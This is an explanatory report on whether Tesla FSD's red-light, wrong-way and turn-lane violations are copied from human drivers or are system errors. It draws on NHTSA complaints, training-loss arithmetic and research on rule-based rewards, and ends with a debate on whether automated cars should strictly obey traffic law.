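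## Were the red-light and wrong-way violations copied from people?

If FSD copied its red-light and wrong-way violations from people, they should look like the violations people commit. People usually run a red light by speeding up on yellow and entering the intersection just after the light turns red, or by turning right on red without fully stopping. Few people wait at a red light and then drive into moving cross traffic.

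A system error can look quite different. The car may set off partway through the red, approach the light at full speed, or make the opposite mistake and stop at a green. The two explanations predict different behavior for each kind of violation:

| Violation | If FSD copied people | If the system made an error |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | Enters just after the change, or turns right without fully stopping | Sets off partway through the red, fails to slow, or also stops at green lights |
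| Entering an opposing lane | Briefly goes around an obstacle or a slow car | Crosses with nothing to avoid |
| Turning the wrong way | Very rarely | At confusing junctions, or where the map is wrong |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane | Skips a queue, or corrects a late choice of lane | Misses the arrow, or has the wrong lane on the map |

The frequency of red-light and wrong-way violations is harder to compare. NHTSA gave no rates for human drivers when it opened the investigation, and Tesla gives none in its evidence for European approval. In Tesla's European tests, FSD failed about one traffic-light test in 40, which looks too high to be explained by copying alone. A commuter who passes 20 signals a day would have to run a red light every two days to match that rate. But any necessary takeover counted as a failure, so some failures may have involved mistakes other than running a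 red light.

### Setting off on red

The website VinDecoder reprints many of the owners' complaints to NHTSA. They are unverified, but some describe the moments before a violation in detail. In *NHTSA ODI #11664345* (VinDecoder, 2025), an owner in Florida describes a Model Y that waited first in line at a red light for about 45 seconds, then accelerated through it without warning. *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (VinDecoder, 2025) describes a car that was waiting to turn left when it went through the red, forcing cross traffic to brake hard. *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (VinDecoder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 another car waiting to turn left set off while cross traffic was flowing, and the driver stamped on the brake.

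People occasionally drive through a red light after stopping, for instance when they think the signal is stuck or the road is empty late at night. The Florida case is the most similar because there was no cross traffic, although 45 seconds is an ordinary wait. Tesla's system is very unlikely to have copied people in the other two cases, since drivers hardly ever pull out in front of moving cars.

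Copying from people is also a poor explanation for a car that doesn't slow down. The owner in VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025) was approaching a red light at about 70 mph, saw that FSD was not braking, and stopped the car at the intersection. The owner later concluded from dashcam footage that FSD had missed the signal and taken the wrong path. Because the owner intervened, nobody knows whether FSD would have braked late.

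AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* reports that a driver in Houston told NHTSA that FSD was running red lights and stopping at green ones. People don't habitually stop at green lights, so the two mistakes together suggest that the system was misreading signals. However, the Tesla owner's manual chapter *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* says that the separate feature of that name slows the car for green lights by design. If the driver was sometimes using that feature, the stops at green lights may not have been errors, though running the red lights still would be.

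The complaint in VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11715178* (2026) is more ambiguous. The owner wrote that the car had twice run a red light by slowing almost to a stop and then taking off. Many people turn right on red this way, but the owner doesn't say which way the car was going. If it went straight, FSD may have treated the light like a stop sign, where stopping and then going is correct.

The car in VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11703475* (2025) stopped at a red light set back about 100 feet from the main road, then drove through it and a second red light before turning right. FSD may have treated the two signals as a single intersection and the maneuver as an ordinary right turn on red after one stop.

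NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts incomplete stops among the complaints behind the investigation, so some of those complaints may well describe violations copied from people. Other owners reported that the screen showed the wrong color for the light, which suggests a system error regardless of how people drive at that light. If the screen correctly showed red and the car went anyway, it could have followed a wrong cue or copied a person.

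The complaints also probably understate how much FSD copied from people. Owners write to NHTSA about behavior that alarms them, and a driver who often enters late on a yellow is unlikely to report a car for doing the same. FSD could have learned to enter just after the light turns red without prompting many complaints. The complaints are therefore better evidence about what causes the startling violations than about everything FSD does at traffic lights.

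This affects Tesla's European tests less, because the test drivers scored every traffic light. The daytime results come in six sets, apparently one for each city, with failure rates from 0.6% to 4.1%. Tesla drove each route many times, so a few difficult signals could explain much of that range. Such large differences between places fit trouble with particular signals better than a general habit of running red lights. Wet weather was not the main problem, since the car failed 2.0% of tests in rain against 2.4% in daytime overall. Tesla rated none of the failures as safety-critical.

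### The green arrow in Musk's livestream

Musk's August 2023 livestream shows how a car could start to run a red light without having learned to do so from human drivers. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic* describes his car waiting to go straight at an intersection with one signal for the left-turn lane and another for cars going straight or right. When the turning cars got a green arrow, the Tesla lurched toward them, and Musk braked.

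Some human drivers start forward by mistake when the next lane gets a green arrow, then stop. The training set could have included clips of these false starts, but they would have to be very common for the network to copy them routinely. The car more likely responded to the wrong cue. Electrek concluded that it had reacted to a green light meant for another lane.

The cue could have been either the green lamp or the movement of the other cars. At most intersections, either one is a reliable sign that the driver may go, so a network could have learned to rely on it from recordings of lawful driving. This would be another case of causal confusion. The livestream can't show which cue the car used, because the arrow and the turning cars appeared together.

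Musk's proposed remedy fits this explanation. Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection in Demo* quotes him as saying the solution was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights", in particular of left turns with their own signal. Suppose the network wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 to setting off when only the left-turn arrow is green. Each clip in which the driver correctly waits then adds −ln(0.1), or 2.30, to the loss. If one clip in 1,000 shows this situation, the mistake raises the average loss by only 0.0023. If Tesla adds enough video to make it one in 20, the mistake raises the average loss by 0.115, fifty times as much, so training corrects it much more strongly. Tesla would not need to remove any clips of people running red lights.

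The passenger, whom Electrek took to be Elluswamy, said that this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights", meaning that an earlier one had handled them better. Drivers' habits would not have changed between the two versions. Tesla might have let more clips of illegal driving into the training set, but an engineering change or a different mix of intersections could also have caused the regression.

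But a green arrow can't explain all the later complaints. In the January 2026 case, cross traffic had a green light, so the Tesla's signals for going straight or turning left should all have been red. The March 2025 case was probably similar, since cross traffic had to brake. The Teslas in these cases must have responded to something else, such as nearby movement or a misread light.

### Crossing into the opposing lane

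People often cross the center line to get around a delivery truck or a cyclist, and Tesla wants FSD to learn this from them. The owner in VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11690679* (2025) reports that FSD made a similar maneuver on a two-lane road, pulling out around the car in front and into the path of an oncoming vehicle. The owner swerved back to avoid a head-on collision.

FSD may have learned from people to pass slow cars without learning to check properly for oncoming ones. Most drivers check for a gap before pulling out. In the recordings, the slow car ahead is large and close, but the empty road that made passing safe may be a small part of the picture. The owner doesn't mention the line markings, so passing may have been legal on that road, but it wasn't safe at that moment.

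Copying human drivers explains little about a wrong-way violation when there is nothing to pass. The owner in VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11725664* had just left a highway and joined a road with two lanes in the car's direction and one in the other, separated by a bright double yellow line. FSD chose the opposing lane, although the road had no traffic or obstacles. It may have treated all three lanes as running the same way, as they would have on the highway. The owner also complained that the car's lane-departure features, which operate when FSD is off, mistook tire tracks in snow and concrete seams for lane lines. If FSD makes similar mistakes, it could cross a real line without recognizing it.

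The network could also learn the wrong behavior from lawful driving in construction zones. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Tesla 'FSD' V12 Demonstration Shows More 'FSD' Flaws* (2023) describes how, early in the livestream, Musk's car drove into the wrong lane after passing through a construction zone, then soon corrected itself. Cones often direct traffic onto what is normally the wrong side of the road, so clips of construction zones show many drivers legally using that side. The network has to learn both how to follow the diversion and when it ends.

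### Turning past the signs

Human drivers turn onto the wrong side of a divided highway much less often, and those who do are usually lost, confused or impaired. In VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11661437* (2025), an owner in Brentwood, California, says the car waited at a light to turn left onto a highway, then turned too sharply and entered the oncoming side. It was about 5 a.m., on the owner's first FSD drive after an overnight software update. One incident can't show that the update caused the error. But if the previous version had handled the same turn correctly, a software change would be a better explanation than a habit copied from people.

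To turn left onto a divided highway, a car has to cross the near side before it turns. If the system fails to detect the median, it may turn too early and enter the near side the wrong way, following a path that would be correct on a narrow road.

A crash in Marietta, Georgia, is even harder to explain as copying from human drivers. The car veered from an exit ramp into an entrance ramp against traffic and broke through two "no entry" gates, according to VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11673374* (2025). The owner wrote that Autopilot was engaged, but some owners also use that name for FSD, so the complaint doesn't establish which system was driving. NHTSA still included the complaint in the investigation's list.

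Map errors could also cause wrong-way turns. FSD receives a planned route along with the camera images. Human drivers can ignore a route that leads the wrong way up a one-way street because they see the signs, but the training clips may contain few examples of this. If Tesla derives each clip's route from where the driver went, the clips contain none, because the route always matches the driver's path. A network trained on those clips could learn to follow the route even when signs prohibit it.

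A conflict of this kind may also explain what passengers filmed in Austin during the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service. Torque News' *My Tesla Model 3 Hit Traffic Cones While Full Self Driving Mode* describes a robotaxi that entered a left-turn-only lane, hesitated, then swerved across double yellow lines into an oncoming lane before correcting itself. The hesitation and swerve look more like a system switching between two paths, possibly because the route and the lane markings conflicted, than like a person making an illegal move to get out of the wrong lane.

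Copying is a more plausible explanation for going straight from turn-only lanes. In February 2026, a car in Las Vegas went straight from a clearly marked left-turn lane and crashed, injuring two people, according to VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11720843* (2026). People do this when they notice too late that they are in the wrong lane. But FSD also did it before the 2023 recall, when Tesla's programmers still wrote its driving rules, so it could have done this without copying people.

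Restrictions that apply only some of the time are a different problem. In VinDecoder's *NHTSA ODI #11692683* (2025), a car turned right toward railroad tracks while a flashing sign prohibited the turn because of a train. Most recordings from that corner would show people turning right legally while the sign was off. Some drivers may have ignored it when it was on, and labelers told Business Insider that Tesla had them disregard other no-turn signs. The violation could have come from copying human drivers, from Tesla's labeling choices, or from the system missing a detail that rarely matters.

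### Imitation without copying

Imitation may have contributed even to violations that FSD did not copy from people. The standard training loss does not weight errors by their consequences. Setting off two seconds before the driver did adds the same amount to the loss in an empty parking lot as at a red light with trucks crossing. A programmer could change the formula to make errors at red lights count more.

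Small errors can also add up over a long wait. Suppose that the network chooses an action ten times a second and that, at a red light, it gives setting off a probability of just 0.0001 each time. This adds about 0.0001 to the loss at each moment, so training has little reason to remove it. During a 45-second wait, the car makes 450 choices. If each is an independent random draw, the chance that it sets off at least once is

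1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4%

That is about one wait in 23. A car that always took the most likely action would never make this mistake, and Tesla has not explained how FSD chooses its actions. But the example shows that a network can match lawful drivers almost perfectly at each moment and still run red lights far more often than they do.

Once the car has started a violation, the network has few examples of how to recover, and Tesla's grading could leave it with even fewer. If a driver starts down the wrong side of a road, notices and backs out, a labeler looking for good driving may reject the whole clip, including the recovery. The network had some ability to recover, since Musk's car and the Austin robotaxi both left the wrong lane, but it may not have time to do so at an intersection.

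This is the strongest argument for blaming imitation, and it holds even if every driver in the recordings obeyed the law. Removing bad drivers from the training set would therefore do little to prevent these violations. More examples of unusual signals, recordings of recoveries from mistakes, or a penalty for entering on red would address them more directly.

### What Tesla's records could show

The crash timelines that NHTSA requested in December 2025 could separate these explanations, because they set what the system perceived beside the map and the car's planned path. Different combinations point to different causes:

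| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The system classified a red light as green | A misread signal |
| It classified the light correctly but planned to go | A wrong cue or a copied violation |
| The map and cameras disagreed, and the car followed an incorrect map | A map error |
| It took an opposing lane for one in its own direction | A misread marking or a map error |
| It recognized the opposing lane and planned to return | A passing maneuver learned from people, perhaps at the wrong moment |

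NHTSA also wants the map version for each incident and an explanation of how FSD handles conflicts between the map and its cameras. If a violation disappeared when Tesla corrected the map but left the network unchanged, the map was probably the cause. This could help explain the repeated incidents in Joppa.

NHTSA requires the timelines only for crashes, and drivers prevented a collision in many of the most informative cases. In those, the agency will have to rely on whatever vehicle data and video Tesla kept. The classification a neural network outputs may also differ from what determined the car's action. For example, the part that identifies traffic lights for the screen could correctly show red while the part that controls acceleration responds to a neighboring car.

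Tesla could test for a wrong cue without examining the training data. It could recreate an incident in its simulator, change one thing at a time, such as the green arrow or the movement of the next car, and see which change keeps the Tesla still. If the Tesla sets off only when the arrow is green, it is responding to the arrow.

To find out whether the network learned that response from lawful or unlawful drivers, Tesla would need to search the training set for clips of similar intersections, count how many drivers went on red, and check whether its labelers had accepted those clips. It could then remove the clips of drivers who broke the law and retrain the network. If the new network still set off on red as often as before, those drivers were not the cause.

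## Experiments that add traffic rules to imitation

Only Tesla could remove unlawful clips from FSD's training set and retrain the network. Other researchers have run comparable experiments on their own driving models, where they know what the demonstrators did and can change one part of the training at a time. None of these experiments tested FSD, and most used simulators or recorded drives, but they are the best available evidence of how well a model obeys traffic rules after imitation alone and what improves its compliance.

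### Penalties for crashing

Early work at Waymo added penalties to imitation, but none for breaking traffic laws. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving and found that imitation alone was not enough, because the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. They added artificial examples in which the car had drifted out of position, and loss terms that penalized collisions and leaving the road. A version trained without these penalties still stopped for stop signs and red lights in simple simulated tests, so imitation was enough for these basic cases. However, they had to hide the car's recent path in half of the training examples to prevent causal confusion, in which the network would stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.

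Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In the hardest 1% of test scenes, the failure rate fell from 4.2% for their best imitation-only model to 2.6%. The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. Lu and colleagues note that their model follows traffic rules only to the extent that it learned them through imitation, and they attribute a few of its failures to this. Running a red light without hitting anything did not count as a failure, so the failure rate would have excluded most violations.

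### Turning the Highway Code into a reward

Dagda and colleagues added traffic rules to the reward used in reinforcement learning. They started with a small vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. It receives a front-camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on about 20,000 images. Then they refined it by reinforcement learning with three provisions of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road.

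A computer can only reward a rule that it can check. A second vision-language model therefore looks at each picture and answers true-or-false questions, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. A logic program turns the answers into limits. For the safe-speed rule, each condition has its own maximum speed, and the lowest one applies:

safe speed = min(limit for road layout, limit for nearby road users, limit for weather, limit for visibility)

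Suppose the limit is 50 mph for the road layout, 30 mph for nearby pedestrians and 20 mph for an icy surface. The lowest limit applies, so any action that would take the car above 20 mph breaks the rule. The Highway Code only advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, so the numbers are the researchers' interpretation.

For the following-distance rule, the program similarly multiplies the normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, which cover traffic, visibility, the road surface and the vehicle. The priority rule requires the car to start slowing down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is waiting to cross the road it is turning into.

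For each picture, the model proposes four slightly different actions. The program predicts the car's position and speed a moment after each one, then gives +1 for every applicable rule the action obeys and −1 for every one it breaks. The reward is

R = average score + 0.05 × share of applicable rules obeyed − squared difference from the demonstrator's action

Training makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

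The last term still pushes the model to copy the demonstrator, so the reward for obeying a rule has to exceed the penalty for departing from what the demonstrator did. If n rules apply, obeying one more of them adds 2.05/n to the reward. When only one applies, the gain is 2.05, and obeying it always raises the total reward, because throttle runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty for changing it is at most 1. When three apply, the gain is only 0.68, and the penalty outweighs it if obeying the rule requires a throttle more than 0.83 away from the demonstrator's.

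### What imitation missed

The table compares the model after imitation alone with the best of three versions that Dagda and colleagues trained with the rule-based reward:

| Rule and situation | Compliance after imitation | Compliance with the rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed: clear weather, wet roads, bends, near pedestrians | 100% | 100% |
| Safe speed: poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
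| Safe speed: icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |
| Priority for pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| All rule checks | 92.9% | 97.6% |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the result on icy roads to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules. The model learned to match the demonstrations, including the violation. This is a copied violation by the definition used for FSD, and rewarding the model for obeying the rule removed it.

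The demonstrator, however, was a program, not a person. It followed a route, held its speed and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, and it probably had no instruction to slow down for ice. There may not have been any ice either. The researchers recorded the driving in clear and rainy weather, and the vision-language model that labeled roads "icy" may have mistaken wet roads for frozen ones. Such mistakes would not have lowered the test score, because the same labels determined both the score and the reward. The experiment is good evidence that a model can copy a demonstrator's disregard for a rule, but not good evidence of how people drive on ice.

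The 0% for giving way to pedestrians may have the same cause. A pedestrian waiting at the curb is neither a red light nor an obstacle ahead, so the demonstrator may not have slowed down for them. Dagda and colleagues instead think imitation rarely teaches this kind of response reliably.

Each rule's contribution is also unclear. The model broke the speed rule 0.2% of the time when the researchers left it out of the reward and 0.1% when they included it. The other two rules also reward slowing down, which was apparently enough to prevent most speeding. Leaving out the speed or following-distance rule raised violations of the priority rule from zero to between 4.4% and 5.4%, nearly as much as leaving out the priority rule itself (6.1%).

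The model may therefore have learned mainly to brake more often. The most compliant version braked while going straight in 38.7% of its decisions, versus about 30% for the other two versions, and accelerated while going straight in only 4%, versus about 10%. The model was tested on about 3,600 recorded images and never drove a car, so it is unclear whether a car that brakes this readily could make progress in traffic.

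The second stage of training also made the model a better imitator, cutting its average throttle error from 47% to 19%. Some of the improvement in compliance could therefore have come from closer copying, which the reward also encouraged. Closer copying can't explain the improvement on icy roads if the demonstrator was breaking the rule there.

### Speeding copied from people

In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) used nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities, and found speeding in over 10% of its training scenes. In one scene where the recorded driver exceeded the limit, two existing models that had learned only from demonstrations also exceeded it. This is only one example, but it includes a recording of the human violation alongside the models' versions of it, which no FSD case does.

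The researchers' own model first learned to predict how people drive, then trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The reward was zero if the car hit something or left the drivable area. Otherwise it was a weighted sum that included keeping to the speed limit, comfort and progress. In simulated drives of 15 seconds, the model's score for obeying speed limits rose from 96.57 to 99.45 out of 100. It no longer sped in the scene where the other two models had copied the driver's speeding.

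Rewarding lawful speed initially made the model worse at avoiding collisions. With a standard training method, its speed score rose to 99.65, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 94.83 to 93.87. Tang and colleagues traced the drop to how the method compares candidate actions, which is to divide each reward's distance from the average by the spread of rewards in that scene. If two candidates in one scene earn 0.90 and 0.92 because one is slightly more comfortable, and two in another scene earn 0 and 0.90 because one crashes, the division gives the better candidate the same encouragement in both scenes. Nearly 80% of the comparisons involved no safety violation, so comfort and other minor goals dominated the training.

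Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed number instead of the spread. In the example, avoiding the crash then counts 45 times as much as the small gain in comfort. The collision-avoidance score rose to 97.32, and the speed score stayed almost as high. The best version in the Highway Code experiment also did not divide by the spread.

### Teaching a model to notice the light

Red lights appear often in driving recordings, but the driver's response to them takes up few frames. In the data collected for *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the chipmaker Qualcomm, about 38% of frames contained a traffic light that applied to the car. Hard braking occurred in about 1.5% of frames, and pulling away from a standstill in 2.8%. During the rest of a wait, the driver keeps the car still, so a model can predict most frames correctly without knowing the color of the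 light.

They tried two remedies. One was to give more weight to frames in which the driver was about to brake or accelerate. Each frame gets a weight between 1 and 15, and the program then scales the weights so that they average 1. If every hard-braking frame had a weight of 15 and every other frame a weight of 1, hard braking would make up

(15 × 0.015) / (15 × 0.015 + 0.985) = 18.6%

of the total weight instead of 1.5%.

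These weights depend on how the driver moved, not on whether the movement was legal. Pulling away on red gets the same extra weight as pulling away on green. Such reweighting can help a model learn a response it was missing, but if drivers often broke the law while braking or pulling away, it would reinforce those violations too.

For the other remedy, Sudhakar and colleagues added three blank "rule tokens" to the model. A token is a list of numbers that the network handles as one unit, and the model already has tokens for the camera images, the car's recent motion and its route. During training, small extra networks use the rule tokens to predict whether a traffic light applies to the car, what color it is, and where the stop line is. They can predict this correctly only if the main network has stored the information in those tokens, where the part that plans the car's path can also use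 it. The correct answers come from existing perception software, so nobody has to label the images by hand, but any mistakes in that software carry over into the training.

| Measure | Ordinary imitation | Rule tokens only | Rule tokens and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted path crosses the stop line at a red light, though the driver stayed behind it | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Model predicts stopping at a green light, though the driver kept going | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
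| Error in predicted speed at the stop line | 0.82 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The improvement at red lights was small, and the model stopped more often at green ones. Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error and did not run this test on reweighting alone. The two remedies together also reduced the general error in predicted paths by about 10%, but the reduction was as large away from traffic lights as near them.

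The 7.3% for ordinary imitation is more revealing because in each of those cases the recorded driver stayed behind the line and the model still predicted crossing it. This supports the idea that imitation can produce violations at traffic lights even where the drivers obey the law. The figure is not a rate of running red lights, because the model was predicting a path without controlling a car, and some of the errors may have been only a few inches.

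But this test cannot detect copied violations, because it would not count a case in which the driver ran the light and the model predicted the same. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a benchmark whose scoring system deliberately ignores a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids punishing maneuvers that the situation justified, such as going around an obstacle, but it also means that a model loses no points for copying an unjustified violation.

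### Testing one sign at a time

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tests directly whether a car obeys the law, without comparing it to a human driver. It has a checker for each of 34 traffic signs and places the signs on real Moscow street layouts in a simulator. Many of the 5,800 test scenes make a violation more likely. For example, the shortest route may use a road that the sign closes, or a line of cars may reach the intersection just as the car should give way. The car succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

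Eight standard planners, the programs that choose a car's path, succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Ordinary driving scores did not reveal the problem. One planner reached its destination in 73.7% of scenes, but its success rate was only 2.9% when it also had to obey the sign. Only one of the eight, PlanT-2, had learned by imitation, so these results do not measure imitation in general. It succeeded in 5.9% of cases. The planners also had no explicit access to the rules they were supposed to follow.

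Smirnova and colleagues then used filtering to produce lawful demonstrations. They added code that forced each of the eight planners to obey the signs, for instance by braking hard before a stop line, and ran the planners on 23,200 training scenes. They kept only runs in which the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination, and selected up to two of the best per scene, which left 36,828 demonstrations. After PlanT-2 had trained on these and received each sign's type as an input, its success rate rose to 72.3%, and it broke the sign's rule in 3.4% of test scenes. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination.

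PlanT-2 needed no reward for obeying the law during training, because the demonstrations were lawful. But it also needed information about which sign it was facing. When the researchers hid the signs' identities in a sample of 580 scenes, compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Tesla's labelers said they were told to disregard certain signs. If a network can't recognize those signs, this result suggests that training on lawful clips alone might not make it obey them.

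### Four remedies compared

Filtering, reweighting and rule-based rewards change what the network learns, while a rule check at driving time corrects only its output. Bansal and colleagues suggested in 2018 that software could restrict their network's choices to legal speeds. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that checks every command against explicit safety rules and replaces any unsafe one with the closest safe command before it reaches the car. The guard works with different driving models without retraining them, and engineers can see which rule caused each correction.

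| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A way to recognize lawful clips, and enough of them | Too few clips remain, or the network overlooks the sign that explains the driver's behavior |
| Reweighting | At least some lawful examples of the right behavior | Heavy weights magnify whatever else those clips have in common |
| Rule-based reward | A checkable rule, correct labels and a way to predict the result of an action | The model satisfies the checker but not the law, or gets worse at something the reward neglects |
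| Rule check at driving time | A checkable rule and correct perception in the car | The car misreads the scene, or the rule lacks a necessary exception |

The best choice depends on how often people obey the rule. Filtering should work well for red lights, where most drivers wait, because discarding the clips of those who don't would leave most of the data. For full stops, if Tesla's figure of 0.5% is right, filtering would discard nearly all the clips and reweighting would need extreme weights. Sudhakar and colleagues also point out that reweighting cannot produce behavior missing from the recordings.

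A rule-based reward can reinforce a lawful action that the model tries by chance, even if no demonstrator ever took it. That makes it the most promising of the three training methods for correcting Tesla's rolling stops. A full stop is also easy to define, since a program only has to check that the car's speed reached zero before the line. A rule like "drive at a safe speed on ice" requires much more interpretation, because whoever writes the reward has to choose the threshold for obeying it.

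Rule checks and rule-based rewards require someone to write down the exceptions to the rules, which is part of the work Tesla hoped to avoid with end-to-end learning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, recommends that a car forced to break a rule do so as little as possible, with a justification that people can check afterwards.

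A rule check is the only one of the four that can stop a violation after the network has chosen it, whether the network copied the mistake or made it on its own. It could have held back the Teslas that set off at a red light, provided they had identified the light correctly. If the car's software mistakes a red light for green, a rule check that relies on the same reading will let the car go. Giving the rule check a separate detector would catch some of these mistakes, but that detector would sometimes misread a green light and stop the car.

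## Should an automated car follow the law or drive as people do?

Anyone who adds traffic rules to a driving system has to decide whether the car may ever break them. Dhaval Shroff argued in a demonstration for Musk that it sometimes should. In *Cars that learn from humans*, Musk asks whether a network trained on people is overkill for a few unlikely situations. In the demonstration, the car steered around debris in the road, "crossing the lane lines and breaking some rules as necessary". Shroff told Musk that a car running this software would never get into a collision, even on a road like that.

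The crashes in NHTSA's files have since disproved that promise, but the example is still good. A car that never crossed a lane line would wait behind the debris until someone cleared it, and everyone behind would have to swerve around both the car and the debris.

### Getting around an obstacle

Waymo makes a similar argument about delivery trucks. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that traffic rules can conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic. People stuck behind a stopped truck go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. One regular passenger had earlier waited several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture.

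Traffic law already allows for some of this. In Texas, for example, a driver may move left of center to get around an obstruction after yielding to oncoming traffic. Programmers could in principle write this exception into a car's software. Tesla would reply that nobody can list every exception in advance, but a network can learn them from examples. However, the network may learn to move left of center without learning to yield first. That may have happened when FSD pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car.

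The debris example also can't justify a rolling stop. A driver may have to break the law to get past a blocked lane, but stopping fully at an empty all-way stop takes only a few seconds.

### Keeping up with traffic

The usual argument for modest speeding is that other drivers expect it. A car much slower than the traffic forces people behind it to brake or change lanes. Most vehicles on American highways exceed the limit, so many would overtake a car that kept to it.

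Support for this argument goes back to David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon found that drivers near the average speed had the lowest crash rates, and that rates rose for both faster and slower drivers. But some of the slow cars had slowed down to turn, which is risky in itself. When West and Dunn left turning vehicles out of a similar analysis in 1971, the extra risk of driving slowly shrank considerably.

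Kloeden and colleagues compared cars more carefully in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997). They matched cars from injury crashes on roads with a 60 km/h (37 mph) limit in Adelaide, Australia, with others that passed the same places at the same time of day and day of the week. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and cars below the limit had no clear increase in risk. At that rate, driving 10 mph over the limit carries about nine times the risk of driving at it. An automated car that reacts faster than a person might do better, but on city streets the evidence clearly favors keeping to the limit.

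Matching the flow of traffic makes more sense on freeways, which have no pedestrians or cross traffic. Even there, a slower car can use the right-hand lane, much as FSD does in its Chill profile. The argument also doesn't justify speeding on an empty road, where there is no traffic to match.

### Children and pedestrians

The best reason for strict speed limits is that a slower car can stop sooner when someone steps into the road. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then slows by 20 feet per second every second. It needs 52 feet to stop from 25 mph and 92 feet from 35 mph. If a child runs out 52 feet ahead, the car stops just in time if it was going 25 mph, but hits the child at about 27 mph if it was going 35. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph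 and 25% at 32 mph.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA said in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough, including whether it keeps to posted limits near schools. A car can therefore obey the speed limit and still fall short of what NHTSA expects.

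The research on full stops is less direct. *Analysis of Motor-Vehicle Crashes at Stop Signs in Four U.S. Cities* (Retting et al., 2003) found that stop-sign violations accounted for about 70% of crashes at the signs. Rear-end crashes, which a full stop might cause by surprising the driver behind, made up about 12%. But many of the drivers at fault said they had stopped and then pulled out without seeing the other vehicle, and a full stop alone does not prevent that failure to yield.

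A full stop gives an automated car more time to notice a pedestrian it missed at first, and gives the pedestrian time to see what the car is doing. A supporter of rolling stops could also argue that people stop partly to look around, which an automated car doesn't need to do because its cameras cover every direction all the time. This holds only if the car detects everyone. No study has compared full and rolling stops by automated cars, so the size of the benefit from a full stop is unknown.

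Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident whom Bindley interviewed, rolls through stop signs when it seems safe and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making full stops on quiet streets. But Drossler doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

### One decision for a whole fleet

Cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake wherever they drive. American drivers collectively roll through far more stop signs than any company's cars do, but each driver makes their own judgment, and one person's mistakes affect only the places that person drives. If cars on FSD met one stop sign every 20 miles, they would have met 500 million in the 10 billion miles they have driven. A mistake that injured someone at one in ten million of those signs would have injured 50 people.

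NHTSA used similar reasoning in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened that investigation after a single media report, partly because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week and had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days after discovering its school-bus problem, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But this advantage exists only if the company wants to correct the behavior and the correction works.

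Pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk when a company's cars break a traffic law, but they have no say in the company's choice. Texas has a public procedure for changing the rules. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), the state's Public Safety Commission can exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law if it determines that this will not put the public at risk. A company that thinks its driverless cars don't need to stop at empty intersections could make its case to the commission. Tesla instead released its first rolling stops to drivers and later recalled them.

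### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's system has more checks on its neural networks than Tesla has described for FSD. Waymo (2026) argues that a network which turns camera images directly into steering commands is hard to understand when it goes wrong. Waymo therefore uses a separate AI system to monitor every path the driving software proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't reload and try again.

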